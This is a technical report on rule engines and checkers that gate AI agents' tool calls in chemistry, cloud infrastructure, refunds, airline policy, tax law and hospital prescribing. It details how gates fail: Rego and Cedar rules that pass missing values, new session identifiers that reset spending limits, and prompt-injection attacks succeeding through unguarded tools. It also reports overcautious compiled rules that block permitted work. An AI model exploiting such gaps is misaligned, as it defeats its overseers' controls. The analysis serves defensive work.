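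The Worksheet also does not predict catalytic interactions, in which one substance speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Manganese dioxide, for example, makes hydrogen peroxide decompose rapidly into water and oxygen. No chart of pairs can identify a hazard that arises only when three substances are mixed.

### ChemCrow's safety tools

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) described ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent that used compound lookup. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 eighteen tools for searching the literature, planning syntheses and running them on IBM's robotic laboratory. Three of the tools dealt with safety.

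ControlledChemicalCheck looks up a molecule's CAS number in the schedules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and in an export-control list of chemical-weapons precursors. It runs automatically when a user asks how to make a molecule or asks the agent to make it, and a match stops the agent immediately.

ExplosiveCheck also runs automatically. It looks up the molecule in PubChem, a public chemical database, and gives a warning or an error if the molecule is rated "Explosive" under the international hazard labelling system.

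SafetySummary collects PubChem's information on health risks, handling, environmental damage and legal controls, and GPT-4 summarizes it. If PubChem has no information on a point, GPT-4 may fill the gap from its own knowledge but must disclose this. Filling gaps this way makes the summary more readable but less reliable as a check. PubChem is most likely to lack information on obscure molecules, where GPT-4's knowledge is probably also limited.

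As Bran and colleagues describe them, all three tools examine one molecule at a time, so none has an equivalent of NOAA's chart. An agent with only these tools could learn that bleach is corrosive and acetic acid irritates the skin, but no tool would report that mixing them releases chlorine. ExplosiveCheck also works only if someone has rated the molecule. A newly designed compound has no rating, so an explosive one passes as harmless unless the software reports missing ratings separately.

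IBM's laboratory rejected instructions that its machines could not carry out, with messages such as "not enough solvent", and ChemCrow then adjusted the procedure. Passing this check showed that the robot could perform the steps, not that the chemistry was safe. ChemCrow also asked the user for permission before launching a synthesis.

### Cloud infrastructure: the file and the plan

Suppose an agent writes this Terraform fragment for a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud:

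```
variable "block_public" {
  default = true
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket" "records" {
  bucket = "clinic-records"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "records" {
  bucket            = aws_s3_bucket.records.id
  block_public_acls = var.block_public
}
```

An access-control list (ACL) can open a bucket's contents to anyone on the internet. In the last block, `block_public_acls` makes Amazon reject such lists. To run its check for this setting, CKV_AWS_53, the linter Checkov reads the file, finds every `aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block` resource, and tests whether `block_public_acls` is true. Here the value is a variable, so Checkov substitutes the default from the top of the file. The default is true, so the check passes.

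This method is weak because Terraform may not use the default value. If someone runs Terraform with `-var="block_public=false"`, or sets the same value in the environment, the protection is off, but a scan of the unchanged file would still pass.

The command `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make before it makes them. It works these out from the files, the variables, the records of what already exists and the cloud provider's defaults. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that Terraform can save this plan to a file and convert it to JSON, a format that other programs can read. The plan contains the actual value, `false`, where the source file contained only a variable. Checkov's *Terraform Plan Scanning* recommends scanning the plan for a more complete result, because the plan adds dependencies and context. Snyk, which also makes scanning software, gives variables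 as one reason scans of the file and the plan can differ.

An organisation that wants its own version of the check can write it in Rego, the language of the rule engine Open Policy Agent:

```
deny contains msg if {
  rc := input.resource_changes[_]
  rc.type == "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block"
  rc.change.after.block_public_acls != true
  msg := "The bucket must block public ACLs"
}
```

The engine checks whether each resource in the plan satisfies every line of the rule. The resource above does, because its type matches and its planned value is false, so the rule returns its message. The surrounding software refuses the change if the rule returns any message. If no resource satisfies every line, the rule returns nothing and the change goes ahead.

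This rule fails silently in that last case. It reads the plan's `resource_changes` section, which gives each resource's values before and after the change and lists the values that remain unknown until Terraform has made the change (Fee, 2021, *OPA Series Part 3*). If `block_public_acls` depended on the output of another resource that did not exist yet, the plan would have no "after" value for it. In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is undefined, and a rule with an undefined line does not apply, so the unknown setting would pass.

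A change that deletes the protection would also pass. If an agent removes the `aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block` resource, the plan records its state after the change as empty, so the comparison is again undefined. Replacing the third line with `not rc.change.after.block_public_acls == true` closes both gaps, because this condition holds whenever the engine cannot establish that the value is true. The two versions agree whenever the setting is present in the plan.

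Neither version catches an old bucket that never had the protection, because both check only resources of the type that provides it. CKV_AWS_53 has the same limit. To find an unprotected bucket, a rule has to check each bucket for a matching protection. Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023, so the omission may be harmless for those.

The Rego rule that Romeo and colleagues published for four-core virtual machines has another gap. It reads only the resources in the plan's root module (the main set of files), but Terraform lists resources from nested modules (reusable packages of configuration) in another part of the plan. A 64-core machine in a nested module would therefore pass. The example is deliberately minimal, and the rule works as intended in the single-machine case they give.

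Producing a plan to scan requires access to the cloud account, and the plan may contain passwords and other secrets, so Checkov advises running the scan in a secure environment. By default, Snyk scans only the changes in a plan, and it needs a separate option to include existing infrastructure. An agent that adds a server next to an existing, badly configured bucket would therefore get no warning about the bucket.

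Finally, Terraform has to carry out the same plan that the checker approved. If the agent runs a fresh `terraform apply` after the check, Terraform calculates a new plan, which may differ if someone has changed a variable or the infrastructure since the check. Terraform can instead apply a saved plan file, so a gate should give Terraform the approved file and refuse any other.

### Payments: a rule engine in front of the refund tool

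For refunds and payments, the knowledge base is usually a set of rules about who may do what, up to what amount. Companies write them in Cedar for the gateway on Amazon's agent platform, AgentCore. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a company that lets only a user called John issue refunds, and only up to a limit. Stripped of its long resource names, the rule comes to this:

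```
permit (John, process_refund, refund-gateway)
when { amount < 500 };
```

Suppose John asks the agent to refund $450, and the agent calls `process_refund(amount=450)`. The gateway collects the user (which Cedar calls the principal), the action, the resource and the context, which contains the tool call's arguments. Cedar then compares these with every rule. The user, tool and gateway match, and 450 is less than 500, so the rule permits the refund. If any `forbid` rule had also matched, Cedar would have denied the refund, because a single `forbid` overrides any number of `permit` rules.

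Cedar also refuses any call that matches no rule, whereas the drug checker lets an unrecognised drug through. If the agent misspells a tool's name, or a developer adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the call fails visibly. Refusing by default protects less if a company starts with a broad `permit` rule and lists the dangerous cases in `forbid` rules, since any case missing from the list then goes through.

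AWS's example also contains a small error. The text allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. A customer would soon complain about this mistake, but one that wrongly allowed refunds might last much longer.

The four pieces of information are not equally trustworthy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the user's identity comes from a login token, which the language model can neither invent nor alter. The amount comes from the model's tool call. That matters little for an amount, because the rule limits the same number the tool will pay out.

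It matters more for facts that the tool call only reports. The same post gives a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and the rule takes the order date from the call's arguments. If the model gets the date wrong, or a customer persuades it to use a different one, the rule can permit a refund that it should forbid. AWS writes that refunds after 90 days "will also be denied", but this is true only if something else guarantees that the date is correct.

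Cedar cannot look up the order date because its rules cannot read files or use the network. On Amazon's platform, an ordinary rule's context consists of the tool's input, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. The gates that Reddy and colleagues describe also read the current database, so they could fetch the real order date. With Cedar, either the refund tool has to verify the date, or the developer has to design the tool so that the call contains only an order number.

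Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests so that every evaluation finishes and the same request always gets the same answer. These limits also let software analyse a set of rules mathematically before anyone uses it. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable by itself, but the analysis detects that together they refuse every gold customer's refund. It can also compare two versions of a rule set and report whether the new one permits more than the old one. AWS also runs this analysis on rules that a language model has drafted from plain English.

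The Cedar security documentation describes a mathematical model of the language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and automatic tests that compare the model with the engine in actual use. This gives good reason to trust that the engine evaluates a rule correctly. The company is still responsible for making sure the rule expresses what it wanted.

### How a Cedar rule can drop out

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. This is safe for a `permit` rule, since Cedar refuses the call without it, but unsafe for a `forbid` rule. If a call arrived without an order date, the 90-day rule would cause an error, so Cedar would ignore it, and the rule for refunds under $500 would still permit the refund.

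One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes such a case. One rule permits connections to every server, and another forbids connections to the administrators' server unless the field `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The developer expected the field to be false for outside connections, but the application leaves it out. The missing field makes the `forbid` rule fail with an error, so the first rule lets outsiders in. The engine reports the error alongside its "allow" verdict. An application could refuse every call that produces an error, but one that reads only the verdict will miss it.

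The standard remedy is a schema, a description of the fields that a request may contain and their types. Cedar can check rules against the schema in advance and reject a rule that uses an optional field without first testing that it exists. It can also catch misspellings. Without a schema, Cedar accepts a rule that misspells the type `User` as `Uzer`, but no request will ever match it. Amazon's platform generates the schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and requires every rule to fit it, which should prevent most of these failures on that platform. A company that builds Cedar into its own software has to set up the schema and the check itself.

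A schema cannot detect that a valid identifier refers to the wrong person. Cedar's documentation advises against using names in rules because someone who leaves may be replaced by someone with the same name. AWS's example identifies John by username, so a new employee with that username would inherit his right to issue refunds. Permanent, unique identifiers avoid this problem, just as ingredient codes avoid ambiguous brand names.

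Cedar is a poor place to keep a large hazard database. AWS's *Limitations* lists a 200 KB cap on the total size of the rules for one resource. If each interacting pair of drugs took 200 bytes, about 1,000 pairs would fit. Cedar's pattern matching is also limited to simple wildcards, so names have to be translated before the call reaches it. The clinic would do better to look up interactions in a dedicated checker and use Cedar for rules such as which staff may order which classes of drug.

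Unlike most checkers, the platform also hides forbidden tools from the model. When an agent requests the gateway's tool list, Cedar identifies the tools that the current rules would refuse under all circumstances, and the gateway omits them, so the model has no description of them to act on.

### Limits that span several calls

A rule that examines one call at a time cannot enforce a daily limit. If it caps each transfer at $2,000, an agent can still make ten such transfers in a day. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source layer that evaluates rules in YAML, Rego or Cedar before every tool call, typically in less than a millisecond, and can allow the call, refuse it or require approval. As of April 2026, when the toolkit was in public preview, it did not connect calls that were individually allowed but harmful in combination, although Microsoft planned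 to add this.

Dogwood rules can close this gap by counting how often a tool has run in a session or adding up the amounts in its calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if someone has approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. If a manager approves the sale of 100 shares at 10:00, the agent can sell 100 shares at 10:40, but not 150, and it can't sell any at 11:05.

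As written, though, the rule only requires that a matching approval exists. The agent could sell 100 shares at 10:40 and another 100 at 10:50 under the same approval. A company that intends each approval to cover one sale would have to add a limit on the number of sales.

Running totals can also fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 cap that issues three $2,000 transfers at the same time. Dogwood records one event when a request arrives and another when the tool responds. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when all three requests arrive, so all three pass. If it adds up requests, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the third transfer is refused. The two rules differ by one word and give the same results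 when transfers come one after another, so a developer who tests them in sequence would not notice the mistake.

Dogwood gives up some of Cedar's advantages in return. The mathematical analysis does not work on rules about past events, and the verdict depends on a record that someone has to store and protect. InfoQ notes that AWS offered the first open-source interpreter only for exploring and testing. Companies that want to enforce Dogwood rules can use Amazon's platform, and AWS has since released Dogwood's Local Engine and an agent sandbox that uses the engine.

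On Amazon's platform, the history also ends with the session. Rules can cover at most the last 24 hours, so they can't enforce a monthly spending limit. More seriously, the software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts a new count. If that software uses a new identifier for each customer request, an agent can transfer $4,000 in one session and another $4,000 in the next, and the rule with the $5,000 cap will permit both.

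## What goes wrong when written knowledge is turned into rules?

Airlines, hospitals and tax authorities write their rules in prose. A checker needs each rule as a predicate, a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false from the data it has. Much of the recent evidence on how this translation fails comes from τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company and has to follow the company's written policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent has to follow them unaided.

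One sentence of the airline's policy reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." To turn it into a rule, a translator has to decide which field shows that a booking is basic economy, which of the agent's tools modify a flight, and whether moving a passenger to a better cabin counts as a modification. Another clause allows cabin changes in basic economy as long as the flights stay the same, but a translator who works sentence by sentence can easily miss it.

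### What a rule contains

In *NOMOS*, a compiler writes the gate's rules, each with five parts. For the basic-economy sentence, it produced this:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `AIR-AUTO-FBD-03` |
| Type | Forbidden |
| Guarded tools | `update_reservation_flights` |
| Predicate | `cabin_is_basic_economy` |
| Policy sentence | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." |

The predicate must come from a fixed list of 34, which people prepared in advance for the three τ²-bench companies. The language model that reads the policy therefore only matches sentences to predicates and tools, and writes no code.

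There are two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks a tool call while its predicate is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks a tool call until its predicate is true. For example, one precondition blocks calls to the six airline tools that change bookings or issue certificates until `user_confirmed` is true.

If the gate has all the facts, a forbidden rule and a precondition have the same effect, because forbidding a change until the customer confirms it is the same as requiring confirmation. They differ when a fact is missing. If the gate has no record of the cabin class, it cannot establish that the booking is basic economy, so a rule that forbids changes to basic economy bookings lets the change through. If it has no record of a confirmation, a precondition that requires one blocks the change. The compiler therefore turns clauses about confirmation and authorisation into preconditions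 where it can.

The same paper shows how much damage a missing fact can do, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the documents and messages that an agent reads. One compiled rule forbade sending anything to an unknown recipient, and its predicate checked an argument called `recipient`. Several tools in the workplace-messaging tests have no argument of that name, so the predicate was never true for those tools and the rule never refused a call to them. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials, all through tools that this rule was supposed to guard.

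The developers then added a check that compares the argument names a predicate reads with those the tool accepts. Where they don't match, the compiler substitutes a broader predicate that refuses any target the user has not named. This stopped all 15 attacks, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57.1% before the change and 90.5% without any gate. Ordinary work in a messaging app often involves links and channels that the agent finds by reading messages, and the broader rule does not distinguish these from an attacker's.

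*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats missing facts the same way for every type of rule. Its gate distinguishes a predicate that is false from one it could not evaluate, and it allows a call only if every relevant rule ran without an error. If a forbidding rule lacks a fact it needs, the gate therefore blocks the call, whereas Cedar would ignore the rule.

The gate in *NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the agent's claims, and each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The gate blocked the agent's retry because the confirmation had already been used, and the agent transferred the customer to a person.

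### Four passes from policy to gate

The compiler first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes a blocking condition for each clause and the tools to guard. It does this five times because its output varies, and the compiler drops rules that too few of the runs agree on. The compiler, not the model, determines which of the two types each rule is, based on its condition, because in an earlier version some of the model's rules were inverted and blocked what the policy allowed.

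The third pass checks whether each candidate rule could work, without using a language model or rereading the policy. It needs only the list of tools and two tables that people prepared, which record the arguments each predicate reads and the tools that can change its value. The fourth pass writes out the surviving rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

| Fate of the candidate rules | Airline | Retail |
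|---|---|---|
| Rejected: guards every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 0 |
| Rejected: depends on a tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: too few of the five runs agreed | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with a duplicate | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 79 | 53 |

Of the candidates, 29 of 79 for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for retail (13%) had a structural defect, including those that the compiler could repair. These shares are a fairer measure of the model's errors than the number of candidates that survived (10 for the airline and 5 for retail), because most of the others were duplicates from the five runs.

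The most damaging defect came from the retail policy's instruction to authenticate each customer at the start by looking up their user ID. Four candidates turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two lookups that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The compiler repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the guarded list. Five airline candidates required the customer's confirmation for read-only tools, so the agent would have needed approval to look up a flight's status.

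Using a more capable model for the second pass did not remove the problem. A frontier model wrote an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool, and the rule would have refused every call. When the developers switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not have worked.

The deadlock check tests each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other. If each rule restricts the tool that the other requires, both pass the check and the gate loads them without warning.

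### Replaying rules over old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still mean the opposite of the policy. Under the telephone company's policy, the agent must "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The third pass raised no error because the tool and the predicate both existed and the predicate had access to the data it required.

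*NOMOS* caught this error by running the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had worked without a gate. For each combination of rule and tool, it took the conversations in which the agent had completed its task and counted how many calls to the tool the rule would have refused. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (96%), above the 90% threshold for flagging a rule. The same rule also guarded the tool that reactivates a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls, so only its use on payment requests needed to be removed.

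Replay takes little effort if the recordings already exist, since it needs no language model or invented test cases. But an agent can complete a task and break the policy along the way, so a refusal in a successful conversation may be correct. On the airline recordings, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings (83%). The developers attribute most such refusals to the agent's habit of making several changes on one confirmation. With so few bookings, one more refusal would have flagged a rule that they consider correct.

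Replay also cannot check a tool that never appears in a successful conversation, as happened with the tool for issuing travel certificates. And it can only find rules that refuse too much, so it cannot reveal that a rule is missing.

### What the gate changed

The agent in the main τ²-bench experiment ran on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters and far from the strongest available in 2026. These are the calls that changed a booking, an order or other stored data:

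| | Violations without gate | Violations with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The developers counted violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, to avoid grading the gate by its own rules. Results were similar for a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the same airline rules. Violations fell from 86.9% of its changes to 7.1%, although it made only 28 changes in 250 conversations with the gate.

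The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate as without it, because the gate blocked 226 attempts. Even so, the agent completed 47.6% of tasks without a violation, up from 32.4% without the gate. In retail, overall task success barely changed (52.4% without the gate and 50.2% with it).

The number of violations depends partly on how the developers read one sentence of the policy, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change. They took this to mean a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the airline violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, and the retail rate from 30.8% to 13.6%. With the gate, the rates under this looser reading are 2.6% and 5.3%. The improvement is still large, but nearly half of the airline violations without the gate count as violations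 only under the stricter reading.

The percentages also cover only the clauses that somebody encoded. The compiler found candidate rules in 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. If a clause is in neither the gate's rules nor the hand-written ones, the gate doesn't enforce it and nobody counts its violations.

In one audit, the developers had a frontier model judge 160 calls and checked its disagreements with the hand-written rules against the transcripts. The retail rules had missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. Adding rules for both raised the measured retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behavior had not changed. The gate itself still has no rule for either, so they account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

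Because of the mistake described earlier, the basic-economy rule refused cabin changes that the policy allows. The person who wrote the reference rules had made the same mistake, so when the developers compared the two sets, the reference agreed with all 228 of the gate's airline refusals. No one noticed the error until the judge read the full policy. At least four of the refusals in that sample were wrong.

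### Other ways to write the rules

Some developers write gates by hand. According to *NOMOS*, four hand-written gates from Reddy and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Writing rules by hand avoids the model's structural errors but not misreadings, as the shared basic-economy error shows. The agent completed 42.8% of tasks when the NOMOS developers enforced their hand-written airline rules, compared with 47.6% when they enforced the compiled ones.

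Another approach is to have a model write guard code for each tool and test it. In a system by Zwerdling and colleagues, which *NOMOS* also describes, a model generates examples of compliant and forbidden behaviour, and the system derives tests from them and regenerates the code until it passes. These tests can catch programming errors, but wrong code will pass if the model misreads a clause the same way in both the code and the examples. A separate set of 61 hand-written tests gives a more independent score.

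Romeo and colleagues generated Rego rules for cloud infrastructure from five plain-English instructions. Their system, ARPaCCino, checks each rule's syntax automatically and asks a human expert to check its meaning. Without tools, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4o produced no valid rules, even when given the documentation. With the full system, Qwen3 30B produced four valid rules and GPT-4o produced five. Claude Sonnet 4 got all five right without help, so a stronger model could already write valid syntax in 2025.

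Every rule with valid syntax in that study also had the intended meaning, but the test was small, with five instructions applied to one fixed infrastructure. The rule for four-core virtual machines, which does not check machines in nested modules, is the paper's own example of the system's output.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, ran a larger test of translating written requirements into Cedar. In 200 cases, they used software to check whether a generated policy permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy. Policies that a model wrote directly matched the reference in 132 cases (66%). With AutoCedar, a reviewer (a person or another model) first approves the meaning of each requirement in small pieces, and the model then writes a policy that has to satisfy the approved pieces. This raised the matches to 178 (89%).

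In one example, a musician lets "band members" download her new album. A model writing this rule could give each user a role and allow downloads to anyone whose role is "band member", but then a member of any band could download the album. The correct rule checks whether the user belongs to the band that made it. If a reviewer approves the wrong reading, no later check can detect the mistake, because they all use the approved definitions. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes a strict automatic check for syntax errors, data type errors and contradictions, but the wrong band rule has none of these faults and would pass.

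Some instructions, such as a daily transfer limit, cannot be written as a rule about a single call. In *ActPlane* (2026), 18 of 38 written rules for coding agents involved several events, such as running the tests before committing a change. Three existing kinds of checker detected 34% to 40% of violations of the 38 rules, while ActPlane, which tracks earlier events in the session, detected 77.2%. *PolicyGuard* (2026) distinguishes airline requirements that a checker can verify using a call's arguments from those that depend on the conversation or on earlier steps.

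### Translating tax law

Tax law tests translation more strictly than customer service does, because each case has a definite answer in dollars. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on nine sections of the US tax code and 100 invented cases. In one set-up, models calculated the tax directly. In another, they translated both the law and the facts of the case into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver ran it. In a third, people had already translated the law correctly, so the model only had to translate the facts, with five similar cases as examples.

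| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, writes law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3, writes facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, writes law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

The cost includes any overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on substantial underpayments, and, whenever the system gives no answer, $270, roughly what an average American spends on filing. A few large errors dominate some of these averages, so the uncertainty is wide, at plus or minus $288 for GPT-5's direct answers.

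The solver returns no answer if the program fails to run or takes more than ten seconds. Having GPT-5 write the whole program cut wrong answers from 24 to 13 but also reduced correct answers by 23. The average cost still fell by more than half, because a missing answer costs $270 and a wrong one can cost thousands.

GPT-5 got nine cases wrong even when the law was already translated correctly. The solver applies the rules exactly as written, so these errors came from the model's translation of the facts. AWS's 90-day refund rule has the same weakness, because the model supplies the order date. The study used statutes that earlier authors had edited to remove ambiguity, so it provides little evidence of how models handle unclear law.

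Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested newer models on US tax forms, whose instructions are more concrete than the statutes. GPT-6 completed at most 66% of returns correctly by direct calculation, even with web search. When it translated the forms into programs and revised them until they matched a set of sample returns, the programs got 100% of a separate set of test returns right. (The percentages fit 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the two figures may not cover the same returns.)

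A perfect score on test returns does not show that the whole program is correct, because the test returns ran about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths it can take for different taxpayers. The sample returns used for the revisions ran only 44%.

Han and colleagues also sampled 50 calculations from programs by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each was equivalent to a reference version. They succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven contained an error by the model. In the seventh, the reference wrongly gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the official instructions specify $200,000. If the model had made the same mistake, the proof would have succeeded.

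### Are verified rules safe rules?

Developers of verified gates sometimes describe them as provably safe, but a proof only shows that one formal description agrees with another. In Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a language model reads a safety request and writes both a policy function and the constraints that the function must satisfy. A program called Nagini then tries to prove a statement of this form:

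{precondition} policy function {postcondition}

A successful proof means that if the precondition holds before the function runs, the postcondition will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives a counterexample and tries again. But if the model has misunderstood the request, it can put the same mistake into both the function and the constraints, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking the constraints by hand. If no user is available, their system chooses the most plausible interpretation itself.

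VeriGuard's results show that proved policies can still be wrong. On a test of which users may do what on the web, it caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of the actions it refused were permitted. In a separate test with planted attacks, earlier steps had already cut the attack success rate to zero before the developers added the formal proof, so that test gives no evidence that the proof made the agent safer. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that fills in the function's arguments while the agent runs.

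*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) uses a solver to look for any situation in which a set of rules would violate a safety requirement. If the solver finds none, the requirement holds in every situation the system can represent. This is stronger than testing, but people have to choose the requirements in advance, and the system describes each situation with a limited set of properties, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The solver cannot find a danger that involves a property nobody included. ActGov also replays normal tasks to find rules that are too strict, and an administrator reviews the rules before use.

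Sankar and colleagues used a model to draft 45 rules for τ²-bench, which people then corrected. They proved in Lean that the decisions of the gate that enforces them match the rules' formal meaning for every possible history of events. In the tests, none of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped was executed. A language model that judged the conversations against the original written policy still flagged 6.5% of them, compared with 9.7% without the gate.

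Some of those flags were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements missing from the formal rules, or false records of a customer's consent. In these experiments, a separate model call stood in for the screen on which a customer would confirm a change. It sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly, so the gate applied a correct rule to a false fact. The paper states that its proofs do not catch errors or omissions in the translation of the policy.

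Rules that translate a policy faithfully can still allow harm if the policy is too weak. In the banking tests in *NOMOS*, the policy let the agent pay anyone whom the account holder had named or who already appeared in the transaction history. With the gate, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero. Yet in 8 of 288 trials, the agent responded to a planted instruction by paying somebody already in the history, which the policy permits. *NOMOS* also warns that an attacker could get into the history by sending the account holder an unsolicited payment, and would then count as a known recipient.

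## How many known hazards do checkers catch?

A correctly written rule catches nothing if a hospital has switched it off or if the patient data it needs never reaches the checker. For more than fifteen years, US hospitals have measured the combined effect of these problems by entering dangerous orders for invented patients into their own ordering software. In one comparison, a drug knowledge base caught 94% of the dangerous orders with every alert switched on, but only about 66% on average in the hospitals that used it. Infrastructure linters have done worse on planted faults, even with their original settings.

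### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit founded in 2000 by large employers and other buyers of health care, runs the test as part of its yearly hospital survey. A hospital downloads 10 to 14 invented patients, each with an age, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and adds them to its live ordering system as if they were real. A prescriber then enters the test orders and records whether the software warned, blocked the order or did nothing. The score is the share of dangerous orders that produced the right warning or block.

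Experts took almost all the dangerous orders from real incidents in which patients were injured or died, so a hazard missing from the knowledge base counts as a miss (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, 2020). A hazard also counts as a miss if the hospital's software lacks the type of check needed to catch it. The score excludes orders for drugs the hospital doesn't stock.

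Hospitals administer the test themselves, so Leapfrog takes precautions against cheating. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, including some harmless controls, and has at most six hours to enter them. Each year, Leapfrog disqualifies fewer than 1% of hospitals for running over time or reporting too many warnings on the controls.

Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with warfarin, the combination in the clinic example, also appears in the Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025). (CPOE is computerised physician order entry.) Leapfrog says this pair should trigger an alert that the prescriber can override, because a doctor can lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's clotting more often. It wants "hard stops", which the prescriber cannot override, only for the few absolute contraindications, such as injecting the cancer drug vincristine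 into the spinal fluid.

A warning earns full credit, so a hospital's score does not show how many dangerous orders its software would stop. An agent's gate that refuses only absolute contraindications and passes everything else without a warning would protect patients less than the score suggests.

### One knowledge base in 358 hospitals

Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, studied Medi-Span, a commercial drug knowledge base. They randomly chose a test that one hospital had taken in 2018 and ran it on Medi-Span alone, with every possible alert switched on. They then compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used Medi-Span. The averages below are for 2018:

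| Type of hazard | Medi-Span alone | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route (such as injection instead of tablet) | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
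| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100% overall. In every category, including the potentially fatal orders, scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

Some of the gap comes from missing data. For example, Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the part of the record that the checker reads. Hospitals normally know how old their patients are, so the more likely explanation for the 22% on age is that many had switched off the alerts about drugs that older people should avoid, or had never set them up.

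Medi-Span lets hospitals set the minimum severity at which an interaction alert appears, decide how far a dose must exceed the recommendation before a warning appears, and turn off duplicate-treatment warnings for whole classes of drugs. Hospitals in earlier studies had also regraded interactions from severe to moderate and changed which diagnosis codes trigger an alert.

The hospitals did better than the product in one category, wrong routes. Medi-Span's editors had left out some scenarios they considered unlikely, and the company is now adding them. The hospitals may have done well because some remove dangerous routes from the order menu. These hospitals offer vincristine only as an injection or infusion into a vein, so nobody can order it into the spine by mistake. An agent's developer can likewise leave dangerous values out of the options a tool call accepts.

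The 94% is a rough figure because it comes from a single test. The only misses were in the route category, so the score is consistent with one miss in 17 orders or two in 33. A different selection of orders could easily have changed the score by several points, but that would not explain the much larger difference from the hospitals' 65.7%.

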